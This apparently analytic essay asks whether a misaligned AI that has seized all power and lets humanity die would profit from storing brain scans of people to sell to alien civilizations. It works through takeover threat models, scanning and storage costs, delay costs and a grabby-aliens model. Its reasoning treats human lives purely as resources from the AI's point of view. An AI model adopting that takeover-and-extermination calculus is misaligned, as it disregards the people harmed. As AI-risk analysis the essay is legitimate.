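# The expected payoff to a misaligned AI from keeping records of humans to sell to aliens

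## The idea and the quantities it multiplies

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. People who study the dangers of advanced AI often consider an extreme case, in which a misaligned AI takes effectively all power on Earth and places no value on human life. They usually conclude that everyone would die. A few writers have asked whether such an AI would still have a commercial reason to keep detailed data about people, since it might one day meet an alien civilization that would pay for them. The expected payoff depends on the size of the possible gain, multiplied by its probability, compared with the resources the AI would use to store the data and prepare for a sale.

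In this scenario, the AI takes over, builds up industry on Earth and in the solar system, then sends probes to other stars and galaxies to turn what they find to its own purposes. Its endowment is all the matter and energy it will eventually control in this way. Early on, while people or their remains still exist, it scans some of them and stores the results. A human record is stored data detailed enough to describe a particular person's brain, whether or not anyone ever runs it as a working mind. An archive of somebody's email would not qualify. Much later, perhaps after billions of years, the AI's territory touches that of an alien civilization able to trade. This meeting is called contact, and detecting a distant radio signal does not count. Someone in that civilization wants humans, for whatever reason, and buys a copy of a record. The AI need not like people or find them interesting,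 since it can keep the records purely as goods to sell.

### Why people would otherwise die

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) give the standard argument that an AI could kill humanity simply because it is indifferent to human survival. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about AI, explained why in a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?* An AI that burns the biosphere for fuel can launch its probes a little sooner, and so reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. If it instead encloses the sun to capture all the sunlight, the Earth freezes. Humans who have just built one superintelligence could also build another, so leaving them at large is a risk to the AI.

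Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments under Soares's post that these gains are tiny, which he guessed to be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. He thought people were much more likely to die because rapid industrial growth wrecked the climate than because the AI enclosed the sun. He also doubted that an AI would be completely indifferent to people, and argued that even slight concern for them would outweigh such a small gain from killing them.

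The two disagree more about how likely an indifferent AI is than about what it would do. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who finds near-certain extinction implausible, also claims in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if the AI holds all power over humans, does not care about them and has no outside incentive to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. One outside incentive he lists is payment by aliens the AI later meets.

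That kind of incentive wouldn't necessarily keep anyone physically alive. Greenblatt ranks the options by how much the AI would have to give up. Preserving the Earth requires the most, keeping people alive in some shelter requires less, and keeping them only as uploads (running computer emulations of their brains) requires less again. Storing a record without running it should require even less. So if the aliens will accept data, an AI that cares only about the sale has no reason to keep the people themselves alive.

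### Where the idea comes from

People had suggested parts of the idea before anyone paid much attention to the whole. While preparing the survey with Yampolskiy, which the journal received in April 2014, Kaj Sotala started a thread on the forum LessWrong titled *Wanted: "The AIs will need humans" arguments*. He asked for arguments that an AI would lose something irreplaceable by destroying humanity. His own list had only two entries, one of which was Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would need people to help them reproduce. One commenter answered that many kinds of superintelligence would preserve and study their own history, because knowing how they arose would help them understand aliens they might encounter. Another remarked that storing "detailed scans and blueprints" of much of humanity seemed to require little compared with the resources of the solar system.

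However, the AI has less reason to keep records of humans for research than for sale. Each further round of study teaches it less, and it can study other minds instead, including ones it designs for the purpose. A customer who wants the actual people of Earth is harder to satisfy with a substitute.

In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addresses future AI systems directly, hoping they will read the document and spare us. Among dozens of reasons to do so, he suggests that an AI could keep some humans as an asset, "perhaps to trade information about them with alien AIs". If it must kill everyone, he asks it to at least scan their brains first and keep the scans, since preserving the information takes few resources and reconstructing it later might be impossible.

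Turchin also gives an equation for the value to the AI of preserving humans. It equals the value of pleasing whoever might be running the world as a simulation, plus the value of other practical uses for humans, plus the value of honouring certain hypothetical bargains, minus the value of removing the threat that humans pose, minus the value of their atoms and habitat. Turchin includes trade with aliens under "other practical uses" and doesn't estimate it separately. He puts the usefulness of humans as a whole at 1 percent or more of the value of everything the AI can get, because the uses are many and hard to calculate. That justifies uncertainty but does little to support the 1 percent figure. The equation's structure is sound enough, but the trade term needs to be broken into its parts.

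Critics of Soares's position often cite a concession he made to Christiano in 2023. In a comment, Soares agreed that it was "plausible" that an AI would save human brain states and sell them to alien trading partners. He added that people who ask why an AI would kill us are usually wondering whether it might leave us alone, and aren't thinking of alien buyers. Later in the thread, he listed the purchase of stored brain states among several "galaxy-brained" reasons for an AI to care about humans. He called such reasons relatively implausible, but said he wasn't highly confident either way. Soares thus granted that such a sale could happen but didn't estimate its probability.

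Two years later Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mostly answer no on a page of its online supplement called *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* They argue that an AI would probably not value fascination, and that if it did, it could make more fascinating minds than ours. But a footnote describes the sale in full. The AI keeps records of humans and sends probes in every direction. Distant aliens, defended by a superintelligence of their own, buy a copy of Earth's record and run digital humans in an "alien zoo". Yudkowsky and Soares call this "the most plausible story we know of" in which humanity goes on living after AI.

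The claim only ranks this story above other unlikely ones, so the story may itself be very unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares still mostly expect that a superintelligence would simply kill us. Having aliens want humans, rather than the AI, does help in one respect, because the story has only one AI but may have many aliens, and one interested party is enough to make a market. A commenter under Soares's post worked this out while asking why aliens would want a human zoo if the AI doesn't.

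### The formula

Whether the AI should keep the records comes down to a single inequality. Keeping them pays if

P × S × V > C

The letters stand for the following.

- P, the contact probability, is the chance that contact ever happens.
- S, the buyer chance, is the chance, given contact, that at least one civilization the AI meets would pay for human records.
- V, the price, is what the AI gains from the sale, as a fraction of its endowment.
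- C, the cost, is what making and keeping the records takes from the endowment, including any loss from delay to the AI's expansion.

P and S are probabilities. V and C are both measured as fractions of the endowment, so there is no need to guess what an AI would use for money a billion years from now. The shared unit also puts different kinds of cost on one scale. Storing data uses up matter and energy directly, while pausing the launch of probes means the AI reaches fewer galaxies, and both reduce the same total.

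Multiplying the three terms on the left is valid even if contact and demand are not independent, because S is already conditional on contact. P × S is therefore exactly the chance that the AI meets a willing buyer, and V should be the average gain in those cases. Because data can be copied, the AI might sell the same records several times, and V has to include all of those sales. The most common mistake is to count a doubt twice, for instance by lowering S because aliens may be rare, when P already accounts for that.

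Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the records costs a trillionth of the AI's endowment and selling them would bring in a billionth. If the chance of contact with aliens is one half, and the chance of finding a buyer given contact is one in a hundred, then the chance of a sale is 1 in 200. The expected payoff is five trillionths of the endowment, five times the cost, so the AI keeps the records. If the chance of contact is instead one in twenty, the expected payoff falls to half a trillionth, which is less than the cost, and the AI doesn't keep them.

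Rearranging the inequality gives the break-even price, C divided by P × S, at which the expected payoff just covers the cost. In the first version of the example it is one part in five billion of the endowment; in the second, with contact ten times less likely, it is one part in 500 million. This form is often more useful because a reader can at least judge whether a given price looks absurd, even though nobody knows what an alien would pay for a human.

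An AI that cares nothing for people would have reason to keep records of them only if it expected to gain more resources than the records used, even if they used a tiny fraction of what it has. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that a billionth of everything the AI can reach might be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and an AI with a use for stars will want those too. The commenter compared this to someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents, and who does not fill 1 percent of the pantry with apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant an actual willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, which he thinks is a fairly natural trait for an AI to have. But he accepted that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive, however few resources that took.

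In the inequality, each unit of the endowment is also worth the same to the AI, whether it is the first or the last and whether it arrives now or in a billion years. An AI with other preferences could weigh the same costs and prices differently.

### What the estimate takes for granted

The estimate assumes that a buyer can check whether the records describe real humans. Otherwise the AI could delete the records, invent a few billion plausible people when a buyer appeared, and sell those instead. The estimate also assumes that both sides keep their bargains, so the aliens don't seize the data and the AI doesn't take the payment and deliver random data. Neither assumption is obviously true, and doubts about either one lower the expected payoff.

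The estimate leaves out deals with beings the AI never meets. Christiano, Greenblatt and Turchin all give weight to arguments in which an AI treats people well because of how a distant or hypothetical party would respond, or because it suspects it is in a simulation built to test it. Those arguments might give an AI further reasons to preserve humans, but they depend on contested questions in decision theory, whereas a sale to neighbouring aliens depends on whether they exist and what they want.

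### What a positive answer would mean for people

If the inequality holds, the AI has a reason to keep records of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare survival as a record to brains preserved in amber, and say they do not consider the alien zoo a happy outcome. In the 2023 thread, Soares went further, writing that he saw no plausible future for humanity that avoids something he would squarely call death. He classed restoration by aliens with other exotic afterlives, which nobody feels obliged to mention when warning a friend about a lethal danger.

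Others use different criteria for whether someone has been killed. Greenblatt counts uploading people as killing them unless they agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. A commenter under Soares's post, estimating how many people an AI takeover would kill, left out cases in which the AI freezes everyone's brains and revives them later. So two people can agree on every number in the inequality and still disagree about whether the recorded humans survived.

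The AI's interests also differ from ours because a large enough price can justify keeping the records even when a sale is very unlikely. In the first toy example, storing everyone benefits the AI on average, even though no buyer comes 199 times out of 200. Unless the AI has its own reason to run the records, the chance that a recorded person ever thinks again is at most P × S, and lower if some buyers only want the data for their archives.

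## What it costs to make and keep the records

The cost of the records, C, includes scanning the brains, storing the data, and any delay that either job causes to the AI's expansion into space. Delay costs so much more than the other two that C depends almost entirely on whether the AI can make the records without slowing down.

### Data per brain

To map brain tissue, researchers fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), photograph every slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. A connectome is a complete map of a brain's neurons and their connections, and nobody has one for a human brain. The largest human sample described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and its images take up more than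 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes).

Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up an estimated 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes measuring 10 nanometres on each side, and the estimate allows two bytes per cube. With 25-nanometre cubes, the images would take up 128 to 180 exabytes (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes). *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* gives a figure of 205.7 exabytes for 18-nanometre cubes at one byte each. Existing compression methods can shrink such images 128-fold while still allowing neurons to be traced.

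A description of the wiring alone is far smaller. It has to list every synapse (a connection between two neurons), the neuron it leads to, and its strength. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so 37 bits are enough to give each one its own number, and a few more bytes can hold the synapse's strength and type. At eight bytes per synapse, a list of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses takes 0.8 to 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes. The round figure of 10¹⁵ bytes per person is therefore about the least that could work. It is also the low end of Zanichelli and colleagues' range for storing a human connectome, 1 petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) to 100 exabytes.

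A wiring list may not be enough, because it leaves out most of the molecular detail, such as which receptors sit at each synapse and which ion channels each cell has. Those details affect how a neuron responds to its inputs. Some of them may be recoverable from shape. In the mouse cortex, for instance, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. But the problem of inferring how a brain works from its structure is still unsolved, and electron microscopes pick up little molecular information. Imaging methods that label molecules in 30 colours would capture more, but would produce 30 times as much data. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a brain emulation would need between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits of storage, depending on how much biological detail turns out to matter, and nobody has narrowed that range much since.

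An AI that doesn't know what its customer will want has good reason to keep the raw images as well as the wiring list, because slicing destroys the brain and it can't be imaged again. Whether keeping both is practical depends on how much all the data would weigh.

### Mass, copies and decay

At 10¹⁵ bytes per person, records of 8.2 billion people would take up about 8 × 10²⁴ bytes, roughly 500 times the world's digital storage capacity in 2025 (about 16 zettabytes). DNA storage already exists and would be a better choice than hard disks because it is much denser. According to *Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage*, a gram of DNA can in theory hold up to 215 petabytes (about 2 × 10¹⁷ bytes). At that density, the records would need about 40 tonnes of DNA.

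One source treats that density as a theoretical ceiling, but Organick, Chen and colleagues (2020) have beaten it in the laboratory. *Probing the physical limits of reliable DNA data retrieval* reports that they reliably recovered files from as few as ten copies of each DNA sequence. At the resulting density of about 17 exabytes per gram, the 40 tonnes shrink to half a tonne. The older figure is therefore safe to use, and an AI with better technology than ours would presumably improve on both.

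To work out what share of the AI's endowment a given mass would use, we need the size of that endowment. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates the limits of what a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. It defines the affectable universe as the region that a signal leaving now could eventually reach. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies and has a total mass-energy of around 10⁵³ kg. About 69 percent of this is dark energy, which may be useless. Of the rest, 98 percent is either dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and both might be impossible to collect. Excluding all of these leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kg.

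| Kept for each person | Bytes per person | Mass of DNA for 8.2 billion people | Fraction of the endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring list | 10¹⁵ | 40 tonnes | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 10 nm images, compressed 128-fold | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 800,000 tonnes | 10⁻⁴² |
| 25 nm images, uncompressed | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 6 million tonnes | 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 10 nm images, uncompressed | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 100 million tonnes | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Top of the 2008 range | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10¹³ tonnes | 10⁻³⁴ |

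A hundred million tonnes of DNA would make a ball less than half a kilometre across. Even in the most pessimistic row of the table, the records would use a negligible fraction of the resources the AI will have, and recording fewer people would reduce every fraction in proportion. The AI might not reach the whole affectable universe. Probes that travel at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter as light can, which would make each fraction a thousand times larger but still negligible.

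The harder problem is keeping the data readable until a buyer appears, perhaps hundreds of millions of years later. DNA has a half-life of about 500 years. A single untouched archive would be unreadable long before then, so the AI would have to keep recopying it or move it to a more durable medium. Suppose it recopies everything once a century. If we apply the half-life to whole strands, about 13 percent of them break in that time. If the AI keeps ten copies of each sequence and they break independently, all ten fail in about one case in a billion, and ordinary error-correcting codes can fill gaps that rare.

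Recopying also takes energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends only on temperature. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the current temperature of the background radiation that fills space, rewriting all the wiring lists once would take at least 1,700 joules, less than it takes to boil a cup of water. Ten million rewrites over a billion years would take 1.7 × 10¹⁰ joules. Real equipment would use much more, but even a trillion times as much energy is what the sun emits in under a ten-thousandth of a second. On the same assumptions, rewriting the full 10-nanometre images would take less than two minutes of the sun's output.

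Copies can also fail together, for instance if a star explodes, so the AI would want archives in many places. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two or three times the basic storage for backups, which is sensible for a data centre but too little for a billion years. The AI could instead keep a complete set of uncompressed images in every one of the 20 billion galaxies. The total would be 2 × 10²¹ kg, a few percent of the mass of the Moon and about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ of the endowment. This would also make sales easier, since the AI can't know in advance where its territory will touch somebody else's.

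### Scanning

At current speeds, imaging one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. Most of the cost comes after the imaging. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, that mapping one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the computer's tracing of the neurons.

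Much of that money pays for human labour that a superhuman AI wouldn't need. Costs are already falling as software takes over the checking. The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030 and gives a budget of $100 billion for one human connectome. Better software won't eliminate the physical work of slicing and imaging.

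Assuming that the AI never improves on present-day microscopes gives an upper limit on that work. It would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ microscopes to scan 8.2 billion brains in ten years. If each weighs ten tonnes and draws ten kilowatts (a rough guess), together they weigh 2.5 × 10¹⁸ kg and draw 2.5 × 10¹⁸ watts. That is more than ten times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but the sun emits 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so it gives off enough energy for the whole ten-year project in about two seconds. The microscopes are about 4 × 10⁻³³ of the endowment, and the AI can melt them down afterwards to reuse the material.

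So scanning would take little of the power available to an AI that had the sun's whole output, but far more than an AI that had only just taken over could supply. Humanity currently runs on about 12 trillion watts, and the project above would need 200,000 times as much. An AI that insisted on scanning everyone first would be delayed for a long time, which would hurt it more than losing any other resource.

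### Why lost time costs more

Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, galaxies near the edge of the AI's reach keep slipping out of it, and even light that leaves later can never catch them. Ord puts the radius of the affectable universe at 16.5 billion light years and finds that it shrinks by about one light year per year (in a measure of distance that factors out the expansion). Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times the loss of radius:

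3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies, a year. A day's delay then loses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of the endowment. He concludes that there is no great cause to rush, but this loss is vastly more than the data would use. Storing a wiring list for every person on Earth uses as much of the endowment as the AI would lose in a delay of about 10⁻²⁹ seconds.

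A given delay loses almost the same fraction of what the probes could reach at any speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light, although slower probes reach less in total. The rate of loss depends on the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating, the loss might be much smaller or disappear. Delay also wastes the starlight that nobody collects in the meantime, but Ord points out that this matters little to a civilization that can get energy from matter in better ways, such as dropping it into black holes.

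Scanning causes a delay even if it uses only part of the AI's industry. Suppose industry grows by reinvesting all its output, and the AI diverts a fraction f of that output to scanning for a time t. Industry then grows at 1 − f of its normal speed, and by the end it is f × t behind schedule. Diverting 1 percent of output for a hundred days delays the launch of the probes by one day, whatever the rate of growth.

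Ord's rate can be used to check others' guesses about what share of its resources an AI would give up by sparing people. Christiano put the share at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², based on his guess, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by "more like a month than a year". At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the AI's resources and a year's delay about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both fall inside Christiano's range, and its upper end would take a delay of five years. Christiano also thought that people at Soares's institute, who are the most convinced that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, held views that implied a delay of only hours or days. That would put the loss at the bottom of his range or well below it, since an hour's delay loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

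Greenblatt reasons similarly in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping humans physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would give up well under a billionth of its resources. He suggests about a trillionth, and possibly less, for keeping people only as uploads. At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of just under two days. Records that nobody runs shouldn't take more resources than uploads, so a trillionth is a reasonable estimate for them too, if making them delays the expansion at all.

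Both writers make an exception for AIs that compete with each other. A few days' delay hardly affects the total they get, but the slower AI might lose most of its share. Christiano considers such competition the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. The exception doesn't apply to an AI that already has all the power on Earth, although that AI may still have rivals far away.

### When a neighbour takes what is lost

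Ord's rate assumes an otherwise empty universe, in which the AI loses only the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries away. But the records have value only if there are aliens, and if those aliens are also expanding, they will take any galaxies the AI is slow to reach.

Imagine the AI and a neighbour spreading toward each other at the same speed v. If the AI starts at once, their fronts meet after a time T, and the AI has covered a distance vT. Now let the AI start late by a delay d. The neighbour advances by vd in the meantime, so the gap between them is smaller when the AI finally sets out. The two fronts close what is left of it at equal speed, each covering half, and the AI ends up with a distance of

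vT − vd/2

Its reach in that direction has shrunk by the fraction d/2T. If it has similar neighbours on every side, the same thing happens all round, and because volume goes with the cube of distance the proportional loss of territory is three times as large:

C ≈ 1.5 × d/T

This estimate ignores the expansion of space and assumes the fronts meet head-on at every border. The AI loses somewhat more where they meet at an angle, but not enough to change the order of magnitude.

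The loss from delay now depends on T, which has to come from a model of how common expanding civilizations are. When T is about 7.5 billion years, delay loses as much to neighbours as to the expansion of the universe. If neighbours would arrive sooner, it loses more to them. The table uses a billion years only as a round number.

| Delay | Cost with no neighbours | Cost if fronts meet after 1 billion years |
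|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 month | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The AI has to decide about the records before it knows which column applies, so it should average the two columns, weighted by the contact probability P. With P at one half and a meeting after a billion years, a day's delay loses the AI about 2 × 10⁻¹² on average. Nearby aliens make a sale more likely, but they also increase the loss from stopping to prepare for one.

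### Making the records without delay

The AI could avoid most of this cost by scanning later, since it doesn't have to finish or even start scanning before its first probes leave. The only urgent step is to preserve the brains before they decay. Current methods do this by flushing the brain with chemicals that fix its structure as the animal dies. The preserved brains can then be kept in cold storage until they are scanned. The brains of 8.2 billion people weigh about 11 million tonnes, which is far more than the 40 tonnes of wiring lists but very little for an industry that can take planets apart.

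The AI can start scanning once the probes are on their way. By then it has no urgent use for the solar system's spare energy, so it loses only the two seconds of sunlight in the earlier calculation. The probes don't need to carry the data, because the AI can transmit it to them later. If a probe travels at 99 percent of the speed of light and the signal leaves ten years after it, the signal catches up in about a thousand years, long before the probe's descendants are likely to meet aliens.

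The AI may also be able to scan without delaying the launch, by using industrial capacity that would otherwise be idle. Ord notes that a year spent improving the probes is worth the delay if it raises their speed by even one part in five billion. An AI that follows this advice might spend a good while on design and testing, with part of its industry unused.

The main doubt is about preservation, which has to happen during or just after the takeover, when the AI's industry is still small and it has other things to do. The AI can't wait and collect everyone afterwards, because people who die unattended as the climate fails would probably leave much worse records than people whose brains it fixes at the moment of death. If preservation takes a ten-thousandth of its industry for a week, the expansion falls behind by about a minute, a loss of 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ if the AI has no neighbours. That is thousands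 of times less than Greenblatt's figure for uploads, but still far more than the loss from using any of the materials.

The estimates here use two values of C, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁰. The higher value applies if the AI has to slow its expansion to make the records. It corresponds to a delay of nearly two days if the AI has no neighbours, or about six hours if it would meet them after a billion years. The lower value applies if the AI makes the records entirely alongside its expansion. It allows for about three times the mass of the sun in materials, so the AI could fill the whole solar system with archives without exceeding it, but a delay of two thousandths of a second would be too long. If preserving the brains must delay the AI by at least a minute, something like 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ is a better choice for the lower value.

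## When expanding civilizations would meet, by the grabby aliens model

The contact probability P and the time T until the AI's frontier meets another civilization's both depend on how common expanding civilizations are. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of "grabby" civilizations to estimate when such meetings happen. These civilizations expand fast, last, visibly change the space they hold and stop only where they meet another grabby civilization. The misaligned AI would be one, so the model's predictions for a grabby civilization that starts from Earth about now apply to it.

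### Hard steps

A series of steps, such as the origin of life and the first complex cells, led from dead matter to a species with telescopes. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that one or two of these steps were hard, meaning that each would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Only a tiny fraction of planets get past a hard step, by luck.

Carter's evidence was that humans appeared about halfway through the sun's life. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence between biology and the physics of stars. But if it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, the rare species that evolves it in time will tend to take a large part of the time available, as we did.

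Suppose a hard step is equally likely to happen in any year and would take a years on average. Its chance of happening within a much shorter time t is about t/a. For two steps the chances multiply, giving (t/a₁) × (t/a₂), but the steps also have to happen in order, and two random dates fall in the right order only half the time. With n steps, only one order out of n! (that is, n × (n − 1) × … × 1) is the right one. The chance of completing them all is therefore about

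tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The chance that a planet has completed all n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time it has had. Nobody knows the values of a, but they only scale this chance by a constant factor. With six hard steps, a planet that has had twice as long is 64 times as likely to have finished. Easy steps and fixed delays shorten the time available, and a step that a planet passes or fails once and for all lowers the chance by a constant factor, so none of these changes the power. Researchers have confirmed the same kind of power law in the timing of cancer, which typically requires six or seven rare mutations in a human cell.

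### Births, expansion and borders

Hanson and colleagues apply the power law to whole regions of space. Grabby civilizations appear at random places, and the chance that a given region has produced one by time t after the Big Bang grows as tⁿ. Each civilization expands in every direction at the same constant speed, relative to the galaxies it is passing. No new grabby civilization can appear in space that another already holds. Two civilizations stop expanding where their frontiers meet, and eventually all of space is filled.

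The assumption that civilizations stop expanding where they meet matters only for calculating how much each one ends up with. The model doesn't cover what happens after a meeting, and Hanson and colleagues allow for either war or a peaceful border. But they assume that no civilization dies out or loses interest in expanding.

### Fitting the three unknowns

The model has three unknowns: the power n, the overall rate of births and the speed of expansion.

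Hanson and colleagues estimate n from Earth's history. On a planet that completes all its hard steps in time, the gaps between steps are equal on average, even if some steps are much harder than others. The time left at the end counts as one more gap. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so with e hard steps the average gap should be 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain before complex life becomes impossible here, which gives e = 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives e = 12.5. They choose n = 6 as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. Carter had by then also raised his estimate, in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Two gaps are weak evidence, though, because a single gap can easily be half or twice the average.

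Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate of grabby civilizations from our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Humans might found such a civilization within about ten million years. If nothing is unusual about our place and time, today is a random draw from the dates on which grabby civilizations begin, so the birth rate must make today a fairly typical date. This works even if we never expand. Hanson and colleagues compare it to standing on a strange planet and judging, from how things bounce, that you could jump 1.3 metres, which tells you that gravity is weak even if you never jump. The inference depends on contested assumptions about which observers we should expect to be. Tristan Cook replicated the model and got different results under different assumptions, though Hanson disputes parts of the replication in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

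For the speed, they use the fact that we see no alien territory in the sky.

### Why nobody would see them coming

If a civilization starts a billion light years away, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, its first light reaches us a billion years later. If it expands at a tenth of the speed of light, its frontier takes ten billion years to get here, so anyone on Earth could watch it grow for nine billion years. That period shrinks to one billion years at half the speed of light, about 110 million at 90 percent, and ten million at 99 percent.

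A species like ours can evolve here only before a grabby civilization's frontier arrives. If the frontier moves almost as fast as light, that species will nearly always live before the frontier's light arrives too, so it will see an empty sky. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against slow grabby civilizations but hardly any evidence against fast ones.

We could hardly have overlooked a slowly expanding civilization. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, calculated the same window for an earlier model and found that the nearest visible territory would typically cover about 1 percent of the sky. Hanson and colleagues conclude that speeds below about a third of the speed of light are hard to reconcile with our seeing no such civilizations, and that grabby civilizations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

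The astronomer Avi Loeb objects that travel near the speed of light would take unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replies that designs for 15 percent of the speed of light already look promising, and that the high speed is inferred from the data, not assumed. But the inference only works if you already think grabby civilizations exist. If Loeb is right about the engineering, the empty sky suggests that there aren't any, or that their territory looks natural from a distance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) defends quiet expansion by machines, which would make the empty sky much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

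If the AI's telescopes show an empty sky when it has to preserve people's brains, it can infer little about whether a buyer is on the way. Our own telescopes have the same limitation.

### When contact comes, and how much each side holds

Expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, on average over our possible places in their order of appearance. This share varies a lot with how early we are. With n = 6, it ranges from 17 to 68 percent across the middle half of birth dates.

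Hanson and colleagues expect a civilization from Earth to meet its first neighbour in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

| Share of civilizations that have met a neighbour | Time needed if n = 6 and speed is half that of light | Time needed if n = 12 and speed is three quarters that of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25 percent | 490 million years | 190 million years |
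| 75 percent | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |

The headline range runs from the lower quartile of the quicker version to about the upper quartile of the slower one, and a wait of more than 2 billion years is quite possible. Hanson first simulated a one-dimensional universe in a spreadsheet, in *How Far To Grabby Aliens?*, and got a median of about a billion years.

The difference between the columns comes from the power n. With a higher n, civilizations are born within a shorter period, so neighbours start at more nearly the same time and meet sooner. Expansion speed doesn't affect the wait, because the model uses the date when humanity appeared to fix how long civilizations take to fill space. If they travel half as fast, the model puts them half as far apart. An AI that discounts distant payments would care a good deal whether the wait was 200 million or 2 billion years, but an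 AI that doesn't discount would care only about what it would lose by waiting.

By the earlier formula, a delay of d loses the AI 1.5 × d/T of its endowment. If T is the time until the first meeting, between 200 million and 2 billion years, a day's delay loses between 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹² of the endowment. These figures are somewhat too high, because the AI's other borders form later.

Expansion speed affects how much territory each civilization ends up with, since volume grows as the cube of distance. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each will eventually hold between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion, so neighbours would leave the AI with roughly 1/200,000 to 1/700 of the galaxies it could reach alone. These fractions are approximate because the two estimates define a galaxy differently.

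The storage fractions worked out earlier rise by the same factor but remain tiny. In the worst case, the fraction of the endowment needed to store uncompressed images of everyone rises from 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ to 4 × 10⁻³⁵. Even for the smallest endowment, the lower value of C, 10⁻²⁰, still allows archives with about five times the mass of the Earth.

### How many neighbours

The buyer chance S depends on how many civilizations the AI meets, because one willing buyer is enough. We can get a fair estimate of that number by assuming that all civilizations started at the same moment from random points and grew at the same speed. They would then divide space into a Poisson-Voronoi tessellation. Simulations in *Statistical Topology of Three-Dimensional Poisson-Voronoi Cells and Cell Boundary Networks* (2014) give an average of 15.5 neighbours per cell, with a standard deviation of 3.3.

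Grabby civilizations start at different times, however, and latecomers get small territories wedged between older ones, with few neighbours each. *Random Tessellations* (2025), a survey of such patterns, includes formulas for cells that start growing at different times. If the number of attempted births grows as time to the power k, they lead to an average number of neighbours of

2 + (16π²/35) × (2k + 3)/(k + 1)

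If all civilizations start at once (k = 0), the formula gives 15.5. If they appear at a steady rate (k = 1), it gives 13.3. The model measures time in a way that allows for the expansion of the universe, which makes k equal to 3n, so the answer is between 11 and 11.5 for any n from 3 to 12.

A reasonable estimate is that a typical civilization would border about eleven neighbours. One that started early and holds a large territory would border more. The AI would meet them one at a time over a very long period, so if the first refused to buy, it could still sell to a later one.

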